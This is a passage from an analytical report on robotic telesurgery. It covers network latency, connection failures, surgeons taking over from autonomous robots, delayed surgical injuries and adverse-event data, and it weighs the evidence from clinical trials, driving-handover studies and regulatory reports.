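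Telesurgery succeeded in 36 of 36 patients and local surgery in 34 of 36, but these counts include estimated outcomes for nine patients who withdrew. Without those patients, the figures were 32 of 32 and 30 of 31. The only observed failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia and the team postponed the operation. After adjusting for differences between surgeons, Wang and colleagues estimated that telesurgery's success rate was 2 percentage points higher (95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher), so telesurgery met the non-inferiority test.

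This is good evidence that very experienced surgeons can perform these two operations over a fast, dedicated line, but weaker evidence about rare failures. Even if 9% of such operations failed, 32 in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty. The surgical teams also knew which kind of operation they had performed and judged its success themselves, although they used preset criteria. Employees of the robot's maker co-wrote the paper.

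Wang and colleagues attribute the withdrawal of 12.5% of the patients to a lack of confidence in Chinese-made robots and in telesurgery. Most of those who withdrew chose a da Vinci operation instead.

Average network latency in the trial never exceeded 47.5 ms, so the trial did not test long delays. It also did not test an emergency handover, because the local surgeon, who had a back-up console in the operating room, never had to take control from a remote colleague.

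### Surgery with a delay of 378 ms

The experiment by Bartlett and colleagues had much longer delays but no living patients. Surgeons in Chicago and Bethesda, 1,096 km apart, operated on cadavers at each other's universities. They removed 12 gallbladders and performed 14 dissections of the right side of the colon, with total delays between 78 and 378 ms. A senior surgeon rated their performance between 4 and 5 out of 5, and the ratings showed no relationship with the delay.

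The colon dissections even became faster as the delay increased. Practice is the most likely explanation, since it is hard to see how delay could help. *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, the journal version of the study by Merchant, Bianco and colleagues, reports that all four surgeons adapted rapidly. One cadaver had a bile duct injury, which the team attributed to poor preservation rather than surgical error.

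The results are plausible because a surgeon who dissects slowly moves the instrument very little unseen, even with a delay of 378 ms. But cadavers do not bleed, and a surgeon most needs to move fast during a sudden haemorrhage. The experiment therefore supports the claim that skilled surgeons can carry out planned steps with this delay, but does not show that they could rescue a bleeding patient. Four surgeons and 26 operations are also a small sample from which to conclude that the delay has no effect, and the authors include people from the companies that supplied the robot and the network.

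### The 200 ms threshold

Many papers treat 200 ms as the limit for comfortable telesurgery. Shaikh and colleagues, citing the literature, report that surgeons hardly notice delays up to 200 ms and that performance declines above 300 ms. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026), the product of an international consensus conference, recommends a total latency below 300 ms and ideally below 200 ms.

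In their letter *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) propose similar bands but doubt that current clinical claims have enough evidence. They call delays under 200 ms ideal and delays of 200 to 320 ms manageable with a well-optimised system, and they question the clinical validity of anything longer. They also point out that real networks vary and that software to compensate for delay has had little validation.

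Bartlett takes nearly the opposite view. In an interview with the University of Illinois Chicago, Bartlett dismissed an even lower limit of 150 ms as "conjecture" and said that nobody had done real experiments on tolerable latency. That last claim is too strong, since Asif and colleagues cite simulator studies from 2014 and 2016 as well as work on animals. Bartlett also co-wrote the consensus recommendations, which keep the limits of 200 and 300 ms.

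More basically, these numbers do not all measure the same delay. Fong and colleagues set limits for the total delay. Asif and colleagues define latency as the time from the surgeon's command to the robot's action, which excludes the time the video takes to return to the surgeon. *A Pilot Study of Telerobotic Radical Thyroidectomy for Thyroid Cancer* cites 200 and 300 ms as limits for network delay but compares the total delay with them. A connection with 190 ms of network latency would meet a 200 ms network limit, but 70 ms of encoding and decoding would bring the total to 260 ms.

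Operations on patients have mostly stayed within the lower limit. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* gives a total delay of 155 ms for the first transatlantic gallbladder removal, which took 54 minutes and caused no complications. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average delay of 164 ms and a maximum of 196.8 ms for a series of operations between Asia and the Middle East, in which the local surgeon never had to take over.

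No single delay threshold can separate safe operations from unsafe ones, because the same delay leaves ten times as much movement unseen at 20 mm/s as at 2 mm/s. Ichihara and Miura's findings are also evidence against basing a limit on what surgeons notice, since the students' errors rose at delays well below 200 ms. The 2025 technical guidelines set no numerical limit, on the grounds that the right limit depends on the use.

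A fixed latency limit can still be useful as a signal to hand over control. According to *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*, one Brazilian team planned for a surgeon beside the patient to take over if instability pushed the latency above 200 ms. The latency stayed well below that limit in both of the team's operations, so the rule remains untested.

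### Touch feedback and reaction time

If engineers cannot shorten the delay, they might help the surgeon react sooner. Labunskas and colleagues asked volunteers to move a guidewire, a thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels, as soon as they noticed a signal. When a light came on and the wire moved under their fingers at the same moment, they reacted in 227 ms on average, 40 ms faster than to the light alone. The gain was largest among people aged 55 to 65.

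At 50 mm/s an instrument travels 2 mm in 40 ms, so the improvement could matter during a fast movement. It would make almost no difference to a supervisor with 3 seconds to judge whether a slow cut is going wrong. The volunteers also knew which signal to expect.

Touch feedback does not shorten the network delay either, as Labunskas and colleagues acknowledge. In telesurgery, the touch signal would cross the same network as the picture, so it would also arrive late. The benefit may not be specific to touch, because the volunteers reacted about as quickly to a beep as to the light and touch together.

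The 89 people in the analysis were not surgeons. The researchers excluded 16 others with unusual reaction times, partly to remove the effect of lapses in concentration, but such lapses are one reason a real intervention comes too late. Some of the researchers work for the maker of a robot with touch feedback.

### Variable delay and lost connections

Surgeons can learn to allow for a steady delay. Variation in the delay, or jitter, is harder to handle because the same hand movement produces a visible result sooner one time and later the next. A scaling factor that suits one delay may also be wrong when the delay changes. Engineers can even out the variation by holding early data back, but this delays every movement by as much as the slowest data.

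Latency on wired networks can be very steady. In the *BMJ* trial, its standard deviation was below 0.1 ms on three of the four links, although it was 5.7 ms on the link to Hangzhou. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's earlier laboratory tests, in which a wired connection had 12 ms of latency and 6.8 ms of jitter, while a private 5G connection had 32.4 ms and 30.8 ms. At 50 mm/s, a 30.8 ms change in latency alters the unseen travel by about 1.5 mm. The team used the wired network for its patients.

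The Chicago–Bethesda link had only 0.03 ms of jitter before the team added its electronic delay, so the experiment's results apply better to a long, steady delay than to a satellite connection whose delay fluctuates.

When the connection fails completely, the remote surgeon can neither see nor control the instruments, so adapting to the delay no longer helps. This happened in the first of five operations that Artifon and colleagues carried out in São Paulo in February and March 2026. The surgeon was removing the prostate of a patient about 5 km from the console. Near the end, a cable at the patient's hospital came loose and cut communication between the console and the robot. The network between the two hospitals still worked, and the console showed a latency of about 12 ms for the operation.

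The surgeon at the bedside took over and completed about the last 10 minutes of the operation without complications. This surgeon was experienced in robotic surgery and could finish the operation independently, and the teams had rehearsed a handover before treating their first patient. Their plan relied on the remote surgeon's judgement rather than a fixed latency limit. Even a strict 200 ms limit would have given no warning in this case, because latency was excellent until communication stopped.

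In a similar fault, a disconnected network cable interrupted one of the liver operations in *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* for about 3 minutes, though the team later completed the operation. The length of such an interruption matters less than what is happening in the operation at the time. Three minutes may be harmless during a pause in a dissection but dangerous if an artery is bleeding.

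Kim and colleagues describe a fault that would be harder to detect. While a veterinarian was using their console to remove a pig's gallbladder, the robot's feedback about its own state stalled for 3.7 minutes. The measured positions of both instrument tips froze, but the console kept sending commands with no gap longer than 20 ms, so a monitor that checked only the flow of commands would have missed the fault. The frozen readings alone did not prove that the instruments were still, because the fault affected the feedback. The team had to restart the software.

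Restarting after an interruption is also risky because the surgeon's hand may have moved while the instrument stayed still. If the robot then moved the instrument to match the hand's new position, the instrument could jump. The same problem arises in the pig experiment whenever the operator releases a pedal to reposition a hand. When the operator presses the pedal again, the robot measures new movements from the instrument's current position. In 46 such restarts, none of them during the stall, the commanded position typically jumped by only about 0.01 mm.

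A second network route would not have helped in São Paulo or in the pig operation, because both faults were on the patient's side. A capable surgeon near the patient can handle more kinds of failure. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes a remote hysterectomy in which a second console stayed active on site so that the local team could take control immediately.

Fong and colleagues recommend a qualified local surgeon for every remote operation. This surgeon should be in the room during the critical parts of operations with a high risk of bleeding, but need only be on site and available for other operations. The lesser requirement may be reasonable when bleeding is unlikely, but if the connection fails during an unexpected haemorrhage, the time the local surgeon takes to reach the patient becomes part of the intervention time.

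## Taking over from a robot that has been working alone

After the cable fault that Artifon and colleagues describe, the bedside surgeon in São Paulo continued another surgeon's work. A surgeon who takes over from a robot working alone must instead continue a movement that software planned and began, possibly after watching the robot make the same movement correctly many times.

In a takeover, a person takes control from a machine that was acting alone. The takeover time runs from the request until the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget is how long the system keeps handling the task after the request. Most measurements come from research on cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and return control to the driver when they reach their limits.

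### Hands, inputs and understanding

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on driving and finds that researchers define "takeover time" differently. Under an international standard, it ends when manual driving starts. Some researchers interpret that as when the driver's hands return to the wheel, others as when the driver deliberately steers or brakes. The review counts only deliberate inputs, which researchers usually detect when the wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The time drivers take to return their hands to the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

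A driver can also steer deliberately without knowing what is going on. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and expecting what comes next. A surgeon with all three would see blood, realise that it was coming from a torn artery, and expect it to cover the camera's view within seconds.

Understanding takes much longer to recover than control. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) cites research in which people grasped the gist of a scene within a second, which is enough to grab a steering wheel and brake. But people who watched videos of traffic needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the cars' positions and at least 20 seconds to judge their relative speeds.

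| What the person has regained | How researchers detect it | Reported times |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the controls | Hands on the wheel, or a press of a manual-driving button | Little variation between situations |
| Deliberate control | Steering or braking beyond a set threshold | Study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| Understanding | Reproducing the traffic layout or judging speeds | 7 to 20 s for layout, 20 s or more for speeds |

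In the department's own experiment, 97 people in two driving simulators read, ate, used a phone or did nothing while the car drove itself for 2 to 4 minutes. Some of the phone users took over quickly but kept using the phone while they drove. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors after being asked to take over. If the measurement had stopped at the first touch of the controls, some of these takeovers would have been counted as good.

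### Why the average makes a poor time budget

The driving review by Liang and colleagues cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Another set of 1,143 cases, from four vehicle manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds. Some of this variation arises because people take over faster in urgent situations and slower when doing demanding side tasks, and because simulators can give different results from real cars.

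Takeover times also vary within a single study, and their distribution is usually right-skewed, meaning that most people respond fairly quickly while a few take far longer. Suppose ten drivers have takeover times of 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, an average of 2.72 seconds. If the car stopped driving itself 2.72 seconds after the request, three of the ten would not yet have steered or braked, and the slowest would need almost 4 seconds more. The driver who took 2.5 seconds would have about a fifth of a second left to avoid whatever had prompted the request.

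A budget therefore has to cover slow people and also leave time for the manoeuvre itself. Liang and colleagues express this as

*time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer*

The buffer is extra time that designers add in advance, partly because they cannot predict exactly how long a driver will take. In the review's calculations from studies that recommended a budget, takeover took an average of 2.65 seconds and the buffer added an average of 6.00 seconds, making the average budget more than three times as long as the average takeover. Researchers often use a budget of 7 seconds, but the review cites evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions.

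Very long time budgets have drawbacks too. Liang and colleagues propose an inverted-U relation, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then slowly decline. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, or find the wait inefficient and uncomfortable. Several studies support this general shape, but the proposed curve is a hypothesis that still needs measurement.

The decline also depends on what counts as a good outcome. In the proposed curve, safety stays high beyond the peak, while comfort and efficiency fall. Surgeons would presumably accept some inconvenience to avoid cutting an artery, so the best budget in an operating room could lie further along the curve. However, surgeons who receive needless requests could learn to ignore the real ones.

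People also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. The 2.72-second average therefore partly reflects the time budgets that researchers chose, and designers cannot treat it as a fixed human reaction time.

### A driving test at a surgical console

In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) tested drivers at a da Vinci console. They connected the console to a driving simulator, attached 3D-printed pieces of a steering wheel to the hand controllers, and turned two foot pedals into an accelerator and a brake. The console was useful because drivers could see the road only with their heads inside the viewer, and a sensor detected whether they were looking.

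All 15 participants had driving licences, and most were young adults. In each of four scenarios, the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant looked away from the road and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded and the car handed over control, 3 seconds before it would reach a pedestrian.

In two scenarios, the pedestrian stepped out from behind a vending machine into the car's path. In the other two, the alarm was false and the pedestrian was at a safe distance on the pavement. One true-alarm scenario and one false-alarm scenario included oncoming traffic. The researchers had warned participants that unnecessary braking would be penalized, so braking hard at every alarm was not a safe strategy.

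After each drive, participants answered questions about the scene, such as what had caused the emergency and which side of the road the bus stop was on. They gained a point for each correct answer and lost a point for each wrong one. The researchers used the total as a measure of situation awareness.

The mean takeover time was 2.82 seconds in drives with a collision and 2.70 seconds in drives without one. Takeover time did not correlate significantly with collisions (r = 0.093, p = 0.489). The mean awareness score was 2.79 with a collision and 3.87 without, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.078). People with higher awareness scores had significantly fewer collisions in the last two scenarios (r = −0.596 and −0.551), but not in the first two.

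Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation plays a decisive part in a successful takeover. This is plausible because most collisions were with the kerb, which suggests that many participants reacted but steered badly. Reacting quickly is also little help in a false alarm, where the danger comes mainly from an unnecessary manoeuvre.

The evidence is weak, however. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of takeover time. The average takeover also took at least nine-tenths of the 3 seconds, so being a tenth of a second faster could hardly have made much difference. The two significant results, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.033, would no longer be significant after a standard correction for testing four scenarios, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125 (0.05 / 4).

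The awareness scores also have problems. Participants answered the questions after the drive, so a crash may have disrupted their memory of the scene. The questions also changed between scenarios. One after the first drive was about the colour of the pedestrian's trousers, while one after the last was about oncoming traffic, which a competent driver is more likely to notice. The rise in scores over the four drives could therefore reflect easier questions as well as learning.

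The experiment also had no control group of people who watched the road throughout, which Levendovics and colleagues leave to future work. Without one, it cannot show how much texting harmed awareness or slowed the takeover. The participants used a surgeon's console, but they were distracted drivers, whereas a surgeon supervising a robot is supposed to be watching.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

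People who watch an automated system may not be ready to take over from it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how reliable automation can leave people badly prepared for the rare moment when they have to replace it. The paper mainly concerns industrial plants, where designers automated the routine work and left operators to deal with whatever the designers could not automate.

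When an operator takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. But physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of when and how strongly to act. An operator who has lost this sense may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. They then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own overcorrection.

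Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for this and must act on minimal information.

People also cannot effectively watch a display for long when very little happens on it. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which the limit was about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. Making them record the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean.

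Automation can hide the first signs of a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. If a surgical robot kept pulling harder to hold slipping tissue in place, for example, the surgeon could see a steady picture until the tissue tore.

As automation becomes more reliable, people get fewer chances to practise taking over and fewer reasons to pay attention. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, and said that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

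Unlike plant operators, surgeons still perform most operations themselves. A surgeon who lets a robot do one step on Monday may do the same step by hand on Tuesday, so today's surgeons have probably kept the skills they need to take over. Surgeons who train after a step has been automated may not acquire those skills. Bainbridge had the same worry about the successors of plant operators who still relied on skills from their years of manual control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends this worry to AI agents, warning that users may never develop the expertise they need to intervene.

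The evidence on attention from driving studies is mixed. The Department for Transport report cites a study in which 27% of people who supervised an automated car showed drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read. In another study, people who played games took over faster than people who monitored the car. Other experiments found that absorbing tasks delayed awareness and led to more collisions. These results suggest that telling people to keep watching may not keep them alert. Distracting a surgeon would not solve this, because the surgeon has to see the first sign of trouble.

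### Can a surgeon always take over?

Patients seem to count on it. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected their surgeon to be physically present while the robot operated, and participants expected the surgeon to intervene if necessary. The claim that a surgeon can always take over and prevent harm depends on six premises:

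1. A qualified surgeon is present, with working controls within reach.
2. The surgeon notices the problem, or the robot signals it, early enough.
3. The surgeon understands the situation well enough to choose the right action.
4. The surgeon can still perform the step by hand.
5. The robot yields control in a condition from which a person can continue.
6. All of this fits inside the intervention window.

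Hospitals can do most to guarantee the surgeon's presence, but a surgeon in the room may still have a poor view of events. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* notes that a console surgeon typically sits 2 to 5 metres from the patient with a restricted field of view. This may make the surgeon slower to recognise that the patient is deteriorating when the anaesthetic team reports it. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgical teams also raised the console surgeon's loss of situation awareness. Both papers concern robot-assisted surgery in general, in which the console surgeon is normally operating and has every reason to pay attention.

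More experienced users may wait longer before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once in each of four scenarios. Novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced users, who waited until closer to the point where the robot became stuck. Jiang and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the robot led people to give it more time to solve its own problems.

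Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, because stepping in early can interrupt a robot that would have recovered. Waiting could be dangerous if a cutting tool were approaching an artery. The result needs confirmation because only five participants were experienced. The statistical analysis also appears to treat the 108 trials as independent, although each person contributed four.

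A surgeon needs to understand little to stop a needle that has visibly strayed, but to continue the operation they need to know what the robot has already cut, what it is holding and what it was about to do. They may therefore be able to stop the robot in time but need much longer to take over from it.

Most surgeons today probably still have the manual skill to take over, since robots that act alone in soft tissue remain experimental. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, warn that reliance on automation could erode that skill, and that the danger is greatest where failures are rare.

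Nagy and Haidegger distinguish handovers that the robot requests from those that the surgeon initiates. In the first case, the robot must detect the problem quickly. In the second, it must yield safely and with as little delay as possible. Either way, the surgeon may have to take over with a needle halfway through tissue or a vessel under tension, when letting go could cause the injury the takeover was meant to prevent.

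The premise about time is the hardest to guarantee. The kidney robot's supervisor has at most about 3 seconds, which is close to the average takeover time in the driving studies. But that average is measured from an alarm, and a supervisor without one also needs time to notice the problem. The claim is false if taken literally, because any one of these premises can fail. A more defensible claim is that a surgeon can often take over when the problem is visible and develops slowly, and the robot can still safely hold its position.

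### How far the driving results apply to surgery

The patterns in the driving data probably apply to surgery better than the numbers do. Surgeons presumably differ in how quickly they respond, as drivers do, and in either setting a person can hold the controls without understanding the situation. There is little reason to expect surgeons to have the same average of 2.72 seconds.

A supervising surgeon has several advantages over a driver taking over from an automated car. The surgeon should already be watching the operation, knows the plan and the patient's anatomy, and has years of specialised training. A surgical robot can also often stop where it is, which a car on a motorway cannot safely do at once.

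Other differences favour the driver. Steering and braking are familiar and may need only rough movements, whereas a surgeon may have to resume a cut with millimetre precision. Many drivers also practise every day, while a surgeon might rarely perform a step that a robot usually does. Driving data alone cannot show whether these differences matter more than those that favour the surgeon.

### The search for surgical handover experiments

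Nagy and Haidegger found in 2022 that studies of surgical automation rarely assessed handovers. More recent work still has this gap. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robotic assistants, mostly lists outcomes such as completion time, workload and user confidence. One system it covers coordinated well with the surgeon in handover tasks, but that does not show how quickly a surgeon can rescue a failing procedure.

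Experiments may also compare forms of control without testing the switch from one to another. Marinho, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, had six expert eye surgeons and 12 novices position a needle inside a model eye. They compared manual surgery, teleoperation and shared control, and tested the robot alone on the same task. The robot was about as accurate as the surgeons. But no trial had a surgeon take over partway through from a robot working alone, so the experiment did not measure takeover time.

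*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes a da Vinci research robot that pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five neural networks each predicted the next movement, and the robot used the average. In successful attempts, the differences between their predictions tended to fall sharply after the first step. If the differences did not fall far enough, the system requested a person, who finished the task by teleoperation.

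The robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials on its own. When the system used disagreement about position, it requested human help in 19 of those 21 trials. It also made four unnecessary requests in the 19 trials where the robot would have succeeded. With that help, the overall success rate rose from 47.5% to 95%. The same threshold worked less well in a two-armed task, where the system made seven requests in ten trials although only one was necessary.

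An early request can give the person more time to take over. In this experiment, the request came after the robot's first step, before most of the movement. But the tissue was dead and could not bleed, and Thompson and colleagues do not report how long the person took to take control. They leave handovers in both directions to future work.

None of these experiments measured how long a surgeon takes to regain control and understanding after a robot has been operating alone. In a direct test, surgeons would supervise a reliable robot for more than half an hour as it operated on a model that can bleed, and researchers would then introduce a fault without warning. They could record when each surgeon noticed the fault, when they made their first deliberate input, when they could correctly describe the situation, and how much damage occurred. A comparison group operating by hand when the same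 fault appeared would show how much of the delay came from having only watched.

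## Harm that begins in an instant and appears later

A surgeon takes over from a robot because something seems to be going wrong, but some injuries have no visible sign at the time. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, explain that an instrument with damaged insulation can conduct electric current into tissue well away from where the surgeon is working. Suppose the current burns a loop of bowel outside the camera's view. The burn takes a moment, but the insulation may have cracked several operations earlier, and the bowel wall may hold for days before it leaks.

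This spread of a risk over time is called its temporal extension. It has three parts: faults present before the action (the cracked insulation), exposure during the action (current reaching the bowel), and harm that is discovered or grows afterwards (the leak and the infection it causes). A person watching the operation can intervene only during the exposure, and only if it is visible.

### Latency, long-term risk and latent failures

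Latency also delays the visible result of an action, but it comes from the equipment, and a faster network or camera shortens it. When a surgeon burns the bowel without noticing, the picture on the screen may be up to date, but the bowel looks healthy because the damaged tissue has not yet died. A better video link would not reveal the injury any sooner. According to *Postcholecystectomy Duodenal Injury*, a burn through the wall of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, can take up to 16 days to become apparent.

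Long-term risk is a looser term because it might refer to either of two periods, both chosen by the analyst. In *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, Logan, Aven and colleagues distinguish how long to observe the activity (τ) from how long after an event to keep counting its consequences (η). In their example, the count of excess deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria rises from 534 to 1,654 as η gets longer. A robot's cut may last only a few seconds, but Logan and colleagues point out that even an instantaneous event can have far-reaching consequences.

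The notation does not record when anyone learns of a consequence. A positive surgical margin exists from the moment of the cut, so it counts even if η is close to zero, but the surgeon may not learn of it for days.

The choice of η also affects how safe surgery appears. *Beyond Reported Rates* (Maglic, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026), a review of complications in gynaecological keyhole surgery, describes a Ukrainian registry that followed patients for 30 days and recorded complications in 16.2% of them. Doctors detected 74.9% of these complications only after the patient had gone home. A study that stopped counting at discharge would have found a rate of about 4% for the same operations.

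The psychologist James Reason drew a similar-sounding distinction between active and latent failures. Active failures are errors and violations by people at the front line, such as pilots or control-room staff, and have an immediate adverse effect. Latent failures are decisions, often by designers or managers, whose harmful effects stay dormant until something triggers them. A hospital's decision to keep using worn instruments is a latent failure, and it also creates a fault that is present before the action.

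But Reason was classifying the causes of accidents, whereas the duration of risk also includes what happens afterwards. A surgeon who touches the bowel with a hot instrument has committed an active failure, because the heat damages the tissue at once. That category does not reflect the fact that the patient will seem well until the following week.

### Whether a harm can be noticed and undone

A surgical team's chance of limiting a harm depends on whether they can notice it while they are still operating and whether anyone can undo it. The table gives an example of each combination.

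| | Can usually be undone | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticed in time** | A cut in the bladder, which the surgeon sees and closes | Death or organ damage after a major blood vessel tears in full view |
| **Not noticed in time** | A burn to the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, which surgeons repair after it leaks | The spread of cancer cells from a tumour that an instrument has cut open |

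Bladder and ureter injuries show how much the timing of detection matters. Maglic and colleagues cite an analysis of 140,444 gynaecological operations in which surgeons injured the bladder in 0.24% and the ureter in 0.08%. Surgeons often recognise a bladder injury during the operation and can generally fix it by closing the hole and inserting a catheter. An instrument can injure the ureter without touching it, because heat spreading sideways can kill part of the wall. If doctors find the damage early, they may only need to insert a stent or make a simple repair. If they find it later, they may need to do a complex reconstruction, and the patient may permanently lose some kidney function. An unnoticed injury can therefore move from the left column to the right.

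A torn major vessel is usually easy to notice. The same registry recorded 13 such injuries from the needle used to inflate the abdomen, a rate of 0.09%. The surgeon can close the tear, but may have to switch to open surgery immediately to do so, and the patient can die from blood loss.

Surgeons sometimes use a morcellator, which cuts tissue into pieces inside the body, to remove a large growth through a small incision. If the growth contains an undiagnosed cancer, the morcellator can spread the cancer even when working as intended.

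### Bowel injuries

The outcome of a bowel injury depends heavily on when somebody finds it. If the surgeon sees a hole and repairs it properly, the patient often recovers well. A burn is more dangerous because the bowel may look intact at the end of the operation. The burnt tissue then dies, the bowel leaks into the abdomen, and the patient may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

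Surgeons diagnose fewer than half of these injuries during keyhole surgery, according to *Bowel injury following gynecological laparoscopic surgery*. The paper also cites a review of 66 cases in which the death rate rose significantly when the diagnosis came more than three days late.

The first sign after the operation can also be misleading. *Gastrointestinal Complications of Laparoscopic/Robot-Assisted Urologic Surgery and a Review of the Literature* describes four patients whose surgeons had missed a perforated bowel. Three rapidly developed sepsis and two died. None had the usual signs of inflammation in the lining of the abdomen. Their first symptom was growing pain at only the incision closest to the injury. A doctor could easily mistake this pain for ordinary soreness.

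Much of this evidence comes from keyhole surgery without a robot, but robotic instruments also cut with heat and electric current. Keenan and colleagues list US lawsuits over robotic operations. In one, a patient died of sepsis from an undetected bowel perforation after a hysterectomy, and the court awarded about $5 million. In another, the surgeon repaired only one of two bowel perforations. Plaintiffs alleged a missed or wrong diagnosis in 46.7% of the malpractice cases in the review, and delayed treatment in 35.6%. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often such injuries happen, since most injured patients never sue, but they show that surgeons and hospitals can be held responsible for harm they failed to find.

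### Positive surgical margins

Kilmer and colleagues contrast a cut into a tumour with a bad stitch or a misplaced clip. A surgeon can see either of those errors, but the evidence of the cut may be visible only under a microscope. A pathologist cannot look for it until the tumour has been removed, and the results take hours or days.

Existing imaging gives little earlier warning during the deep cuts of a kidney operation. Near-infrared fluorescence, which makes some tissue glow under a special camera, penetrates only a few millimetres. Ultrasound reaches deeper but cannot cross the air gaps the cuts create. Repeating the scan would also mean changing instruments while the kidney has no blood supply. Surgeons therefore usually scan only once, just before they start to cut.

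A late pathology result is still useful, because if it shows cancer at the edge of the specimen, doctors can watch the patient more closely or try to treat the remaining disease. But if the surgeon cut into the tumour, the same cut may already have released cancer cells, and Kilmer and colleagues describe that spread as irreversible.

### How small risks add up

Surgery and other fast automated work often consist of many similar actions, each with a small chance of failure. If each action fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* actions succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

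*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Chance of failure per action | After 10 actions | After 100 actions | After 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |

Speed does not necessarily raise the risk of a single operation, because removing a tumour takes roughly the same number of cuts whether the robot works quickly or slowly. Speed matters more for a machine that works continuously. If each action has a 0.01% chance of failure, a machine that acts once a minute has about a 0.6% chance of at least one failure in an hour, while one that acts once a second has about a 30% chance.

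The formula also helps to interpret a perfect record. The Johns Hopkins kidney robot made 77 cuts in eight operations on model kidneys without a positive margin. To find how high the failure rate could still be, one can look for the value of *p* at which such a run of successes would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

The upper limits at 95% confidence are 3.8% per cut, based on 77 cuts, and 31% per operation, based on eight operations. The true rates could be far lower. The two limits are equivalent because the robot made about ten cuts per operation, and a 3.8% risk per cut adds up to about 31% over that many.

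Kilmer and colleagues cite a clinical positive-margin rate of 5.5%. The robot would need 53 successful operations in a row to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and 299 to show that its rate is below 1%. Such a test is slow when failures appear only in pathology results, because researchers have to wait for the laboratory before they can count each success.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because the eight models copied at most four patients' anatomy and the same robot made every cut. A calibration error or a gap in a neural network's training could spoil several cuts in one operation and none in the next. If failures cluster like this, 77 cuts provide less evidence than 77 independent tests, so the limit of 3.8% per cut is too optimistic. But several failures would then fall in the same operation, so a given failure rate per cut would affect fewer operations than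 the formula predicts. The limit of 31% assumes only that the operations are independent of each other. It also describes the robot with occasional human help.

### Reports of harm from robotic surgery

Reports to regulators cover far more operations, but their evidence is of much lower quality. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues studied reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected problems with medical devices. They used software to extract details from the written descriptions, such as the type of operation and what had gone wrong, then checked the results by hand.

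The 10,624 reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 on, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 operations. The table lists the most common types of malfunction that affected patients or interrupted surgery. The types overlap because one report could describe several problems.

| Malfunction | Reports | Reports classed as injuries | Reports classed as deaths |
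|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 (8%) | 1 |
| Electrical sparks, or burns and holes in an instrument's tip cover | 1,111 | 193 (17%) | 0 |
| Instruments moved or switched on or off unintentionally | 1,078 | 52 (5%) | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 (4%) | 1 |
| Video problems | 275 | 18 (7%) | 0 |

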